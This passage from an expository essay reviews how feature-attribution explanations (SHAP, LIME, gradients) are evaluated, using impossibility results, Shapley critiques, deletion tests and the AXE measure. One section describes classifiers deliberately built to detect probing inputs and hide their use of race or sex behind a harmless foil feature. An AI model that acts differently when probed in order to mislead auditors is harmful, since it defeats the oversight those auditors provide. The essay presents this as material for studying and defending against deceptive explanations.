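The bound is also a worst-case result, so it shows that a rule fails for some models but not how often training produces such models. If most models in some application make predictions that rise or fall steadily with the dose, then a positive attribution for an above-average dose is fair evidence of a rising curve. That inference depends as much on prior knowledge of the models as on the attribution.

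Other researchers have described the theorem in ways that miss this. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. But complete and linear methods do exist, and they may agree perfectly, as they do on all three dose models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as showing that linear models cannot capture complex ones. It presents its own result as more pessimistic, because a single group of correlated features is enough to make attribution fail on very simple functions, and it recommends attributing to groups of features instead. But the dose curves are simple, and grouping cannot help when there is only one feature. The attribution lacks information about the slope. The theorem also differs from Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch result, which concerns a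 surrogate used outside the neighbourhood it was fitted to.

### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose that users decide what they want to know and then query the model about it. The doctor can enter 4.5 mg and 5.5 mg and compare the two outputs, which answers the doctor's question for all three models in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues report that this simple approach can outperform much more complex attribution methods once the user has defined the task.

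If the curve could have any shape, two queries are not enough. We can check whether the output stays within some limit near the patient by drawing nearby inputs at random. If 1% of them break the limit, 300 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If only 0.1% do, the same chance takes about 3,000 draws, and if only 0.015% do, about 20,000. That is a lot of model calls, but IME needed three times as many in the earlier example with 20 features and a margin of 0.01.

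Querying the model near x is itself a perturbation method. The theorem is therefore an argument against compressing the model's responses into one number per feature before knowing what the user will ask, not against changing inputs. The drawback of direct queries is that each new question needs new ones. A bank can fit a list of attributions in a refusal letter, but not the answers to every possible question. As with other perturbation methods, the changed inputs may also be unrealistic, since a patient whose dose alone changes may not resemble any real patient.

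### An irrelevant feature with the largest attribution

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, offer a different criticism of Shapley values, based on logic. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their values in x guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is a minimal reason if no feature can be dropped from it without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal reason and irrelevant otherwise. The same features are relevant if one starts instead from minimal changes, the smallest sets of features whose values one would have to alter to change the prediction.

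Their example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. We can read it as a bank's program that sends a payment to a junior reviewer if the recipient is new and exactly one of three warning signs is present. Payments with more signs go to someone else. The payment being explained has a new recipient and no warning signs, so the program outputs 0, meaning it doesn't go to the junior reviewer. The only minimal reason is the absence of all three signs. With no signs, the output is 0 whether or not the recipient is new, so that feature is irrelevant.

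For the Shapley values, Marques-Silva and Huang let v(S) be the average output when all combinations of the remaining features are equally likely:

| Feature | Part of a minimal reason? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient is new | No | +0.172 |
| First warning sign absent | Yes | −0.120 |
| Second warning sign absent | Yes | −0.120 |
| Third warning sign absent | Yes | −0.120 |

The irrelevant feature gets the largest attribution, even though the calculation is correct. Three of the 16 possible payments go to the junior reviewer, and all three have a new recipient, so learning that the recipient is new doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8.

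One could reply that the sign is positive because the new recipient pushed the payment towards review, even though the missing warning signs outweighed it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this reply because the feature plays no part in producing the 0 or in changing it. They dismiss it too quickly, because if the recipient were not new, no single warning sign could send this payment to the junior reviewer. The new recipient therefore does bring the payment closer to review. But their critique does hold against anyone who reads the largest attribution as the main reason for the decision, as many users will.

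They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature gets a larger attribution than a relevant one, ignoring signs, for at least one of the 16 inputs. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature gets the largest attribution of all for at least one input. Counted by input, the rates fall to about 10% and 0.16%. All of these figures weight every function equally, but trained models are not a random sample of functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals also exist for larger numbers of features, but leaves their frequency to future work. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an earlier paper on the same problem, counts reversals for individual instances of actual classifiers. In one of the milder cases, a parity problem, nearly all features are relevant and the only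 irrelevant one scores below several of the others.

### Changing the value function instead

A year later, the critics proposed new value functions to fix the problem. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva argue that the fault lies entirely in v, not in the Shapley value, and say that their new definition of the scores avoids every known bad case. One of the new functions requires only a decision on whether a set of features is sufficient for the prediction (*The Explanation Game*, 2025).

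Let v(S) be 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. For the payment, v is 1 only for sets that contain all three warning signs, so each sign gets 1/3 and the recipient gets 0. The repair works for every irrelevant feature, because a feature can turn an insufficient set into a sufficient one only if it belongs to a minimal reason. An irrelevant feature belongs to none, so it is a dummy in the new game and gets zero by the dummy axiom. Both sets of attributions satisfy all four Shapley axioms, and whether the recipient ranks first or last depends only on the choice of v.

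The repair gives no more credit to a set of features that preserves the prediction in 99.9% of cases than to one that never does. If a model with 20 features is so complicated that only the full set guarantees the prediction, every feature gets 1/20, and the explanation contains no information about which features matter most. The attributions also lose their signs, so they no longer show that the new recipient counted in favour of review. For models that predict a number, Létoffé and colleagues need a threshold for how large a difference counts as a change, and the user has to choose it.

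Verifying sufficiency without access to the model's structure also takes a lot of computation, as it does for the global sufficient reasons in Amgoud and Cooper's scheme. It can be much easier with that access, and Létoffé and colleagues identify families of classifiers for which the new scores are tractable. They also suggest a small change to the SHAP software that barely slows it down but removes only some of the known problems.

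### Removing the features an explanation ranks highest

Many researchers prefer to test explanations by experiment. For a deletion curve, the tester removes features one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and plots the model's output after each step. A good ranking makes the output drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For an insertion curve, the tester starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order, and a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues used both curves to compare RISE with LIME and occlusion.

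The tester has to remove features somehow, and this brings back every problem of choosing a replacement value. Take a model that returns a + b, for an instance with a = 3 and b = 1, and let the averages in the data be 2.5 for a and −1 for b. A method that removes features by setting them to zero gives a an attribution of 3 and b an attribution of 1. One that sets them to their averages gives 0.5 and 2. The output starts at 4, and these are the outputs after the tester deletes the top feature:

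| Top-ranked feature | Tester sets it to zero | Tester sets it to its average |
|---|---|---|
| a (from the method that uses zeros) | 1 | 3.5 |
| b (from the method that uses averages) | 3 | 2 |

Lower scores are better, so each method does best on the test that removes features the way that method does. Both methods describe the model exactly. Han and colleagues also found that, on real data, each method did best on the kind of perturbation it was fitted to.

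Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes the dependence explicit. The tester chooses a distribution of perturbations. For each one, the attributions of the changed features predict how far the output will fall, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction. For "x1 OR x2" at (1, 1) with zeros as the baseline, removing one feature at a time gives attributions of 0 and 0, while the Shapley value gives 1/2 and 1/2:

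| Perturbations in the test | Infidelity of (0, 0) | Infidelity of (1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature removed | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both features removed | 1 | 0 |
| Every combination, equally often | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Each explanation is perfect on one version of the test and poor on another. On the last version, attributions of 1/3 and 1/3 score better than both, with an infidelity of 0.083. Fitting a linear surrogate to that version's perturbations, while forcing it to match the model at x, gives these attributions.

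In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out that if a test measures how well an explanation predicts the model's outputs for artificial inputs near x, a method defined to minimise the test's error will score best by definition. With normally distributed noise and squared error, that method is a form of LIME. As the noise shrinks, it becomes the gradient. If the inputs are instead made by replacing features with their averages, and are suitably weighted, it becomes SHAP. They find that two popular measures, PGI and PGU, tend to favour LIME and gradient methods. PGI adds noise to the features ranked highest and records how much the output changes. PGU does the same to the features ranked lowest, where the change should be small.

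Retraining avoids such artificial inputs. In remove-and-retrain tests, which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2018, the tester deletes the top-ranked features from every case in the dataset, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model is trained on inputs with missing features, so these inputs are no longer unfamiliar, but it is a different model from the one being explained. If the original used only sensor A, and sensor B always shows the same reading as A, the correct explanation ranks A first and gives B no credit. After the tester deletes A, the new model learns to use B and its accuracy does not drop, so the correct explanation fails the test. Retraining measures which information the remaining data cannot replace, which is useful for selecting features but less informative about one trained model.

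### Models whose contributions are known

If the model is a sum of separate terms, the tester can look up what each term contributes without perturbing anything. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, generated thousands of such models from random formulas, and also trained additive models and sparse neural networks on real data. They object to an earlier proposal that used gradients as the ground truth, because a feature can contribute positively to a decision where its gradient is negative, as in the dose model with the falling curve.

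A term in the model can involve several features, but the tested methods return one number per feature. Carmichael and Scheirer link every term of the model to every part of the explanation that shares a feature with it, and compare totals within each linked group. For the model 2·x1 + x2·x3, they compare the attribution of x1 with 2·x1, and the sum of the attributions of x2 and x3 with x2·x3. How the explanation splits the product between x2 and x3 doesn't affect the result. A method could do well on this comparison by grouping all features together, so they also report how closely the parts in each group match. In this example, x1 matches exactly and scores 1, while x2 and x3 each cover half of the product's features and score 1/2, so the average over the two groups is 3/4.

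They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP for dependent features, MAPLE and partial dependence plots, which average the model's output over the data for each value of a feature. KernelSHAP did best, but all the methods began to fail as the number of features and interactions grew. Some explanations added up to the right prediction but divided it wrongly among the features, and checking for efficiency would not reveal this error.

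KernelSHAP had an advantage in this test. With marginal removal, exact Shapley values always give each linked group its correct total, measured from the average, because efficiency holds for the group's terms and features outside the group are dummies in those terms. KernelSHAP's errors on larger models should therefore come mostly from sampling. Even if an explanation scored perfectly, the doctor could not tell from it whether a higher dose raises the risk, because the dose contributes exactly 0.3 in all three models.

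### When methods disagree

In practice people often run several methods on one prediction and get different answers. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, who found the low rank correlations between methods mentioned earlier, named this the disagreement problem. Several other measures of agreement are in use, and Rawal and colleagues list their definitions. Two explanations of a diabetes prediction show how they differ:

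| Rank | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Glucose (+) | Body mass index (+) |
| 2 | Body mass index (+) | Glucose (+) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Blood pressure (−) |

Feature agreement is the share of top features that the two lists have in common, here 2/3. Sign agreement also requires the same sign and is again 2/3. Rank agreement instead requires the same position and is 0. Pairwise rank agreement ignores the cut-off and counts how many pairs of features both explanations put in the same order. Because these measures can differ for the same two explanations, a researcher has some room to choose one that shows high or low agreement.

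Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, a patient's glucose may matter a great deal when compared with the average patient's, while small changes around its current value barely change the prediction. SHAP would then give glucose a large score and the gradient would give it a small one, and both would be right. Agreement is weak evidence that the methods are right, because methods that share an assumption share its errors. Carmichael and Scheirer cite the finding that practitioners have no principled way of resolving disagreements between methods, which is to be expected if they haven't been told that the methods answer different questions.

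### A test without a known answer

Rawal and colleagues designed AXE to choose between conflicting explanations without artificial inputs or a list of correct attributions. They start from the principles that a measure of explanation quality should allow the best explanation to vary between instances, allow it to change when the model changes, and not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Comparing every explanation of a linear model with the model's coefficients, a common practice, violates the first principle because the coefficients are the same for every instance.

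AXE asks whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output. For each instance it takes these steps:

1. Keep the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs.
2. Find the k cases in the dataset that are closest to the instance on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the instance from its outputs for those k cases.

The score is the share of instances for which the prediction is right. In one illustration, the data form four clusters centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 if x1 is positive. Neighbours chosen by x1 all have the same output, so an explanation that ranks x1 first scores close to 1. An explanation that ranks x2 first scores about 0.5, because neighbours chosen by x2 come from both sides of the boundary. PGI gives both explanations a score of 0 until its noise is wide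 enough to move inputs across the boundary, and by then many of the inputs are unrealistic.

Their main experiment uses models built to deceive. Slack and colleagues had shown in 2019 how to make a model that decides by a protected attribute, such as race or sex, on real cases but switches to a harmless "foil" feature when it detects an artificial input. LIME and SHAP mostly query artificial inputs, so they report the foil. Rawal and colleagues rebuilt ten such models from three datasets on credit and crime. They then wrote explanations by hand, some naming the protected attribute as most important and others naming a foil, and checked whether each measure preferred the honest ones:

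| Measure | Models on which it failed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| AXE | 0 |
| PGI | 3 |
| PGU | 7 |

AXE scored the honest explanations between 0.955 and 1.000 and the foils between 0.680 and 0.765. PGI sometimes scored the honest explanation only slightly above the foil. On one model built from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, it scored the protected attribute at 0.006 and the foil at 0, while explanations that named neither scored 0.067. In a separate comparison of seven explanation methods on four datasets, PGI and PGU both gave surprisingly good scores to a method that returned random numbers.

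The deceptive models suit AXE unusually well. Each uses one feature to classify real cases, so knowing that feature is enough to recover the prediction. Where several features matter jointly, as in the parity example, no single feature predicts the output, and AXE can't recover the prediction until n is large enough. Rawal and colleagues suggest averaging over all values of n, which helps. They also score individual explanations. With k = 5, a single neighbour changes the score by 0.2, and for one diabetes prediction the gradient scored 0.4, LIME 0.6, Integrated Gradients 0.8 and SHAP 1.0.

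A more serious weakness is that AXE rewards features that predict the output, whether or not the model uses them. If a model outputs 1 when x1 is positive, and x2 has a correlation of 0.99 with x1, an explanation that names x2 will score about 0.955, which equals the lowest score of the honest explanations in the experiment. An auditor could therefore accept an explanation that names a postcode when the model actually used race. The choice between explaining the model and explaining the data is an old one, and AXE rewards explaining the data. AXE is also less informative when events are rare. In Honegger's machine data, the prediction is "no failure" for almost every row, so neighbours chosen by any features would nearly always give the right answer.

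### What people do with the explanations

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) had found 362 publications with automatic measures of explanation quality by January 2025, which they sorted into 41 groups. Studies with people are much rarer. According to a review cited by Rawal and colleagues, one in seven of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods included a user study, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

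Robnik-Šikonja describes a study by Štrumbelj and colleagues in which oncologists reviewed IME's explanations of breast cancer recurrence predictions. The oncologists found the explanations useful and agreed with the contributions IME had computed. Agreement with experts shows that an explanation is plausible, but Dembinsky and colleagues point out that plausible explanations need not be faithful to the model. If the model had learned something false, a faithful explanation should have made the oncologists object, and they would have had no way to tell whether the model or the explanation was wrong.

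In the sales case, Bohanec, Robnik-Šikonja and colleagues used both methods to explain forecasts of whether a company would win a contract with a business customer. Sales staff could check their own assumptions against the explanations and explore what would happen if a feature of the deal changed. The second use is close to the direct querying that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Robnik-Šikonja reports that a framework combining accurate models with these explanations reduced error and supported decision-makers. Because this result is for the combination, the accurate models alone could have reduced the error.

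Testing what an explanation adds requires giving some people the prediction alone, giving others the same prediction with an explanation, and including cases where the prediction is wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2021, on advice about insulin doses. People followed the advice more readily when it came with an explanation, even when the advice was wrong, and their decisions were no better than those of people who saw no explanation. The explanations were rules and similar past cases, so the result may not apply to attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues treat the danger as general, since people tend to accept a prediction that comes with an explanation without examining the explanation closely. A doctor who sees "+0.3" next to the dose may trust the prediction more without learning anything about what a higher dose would do.
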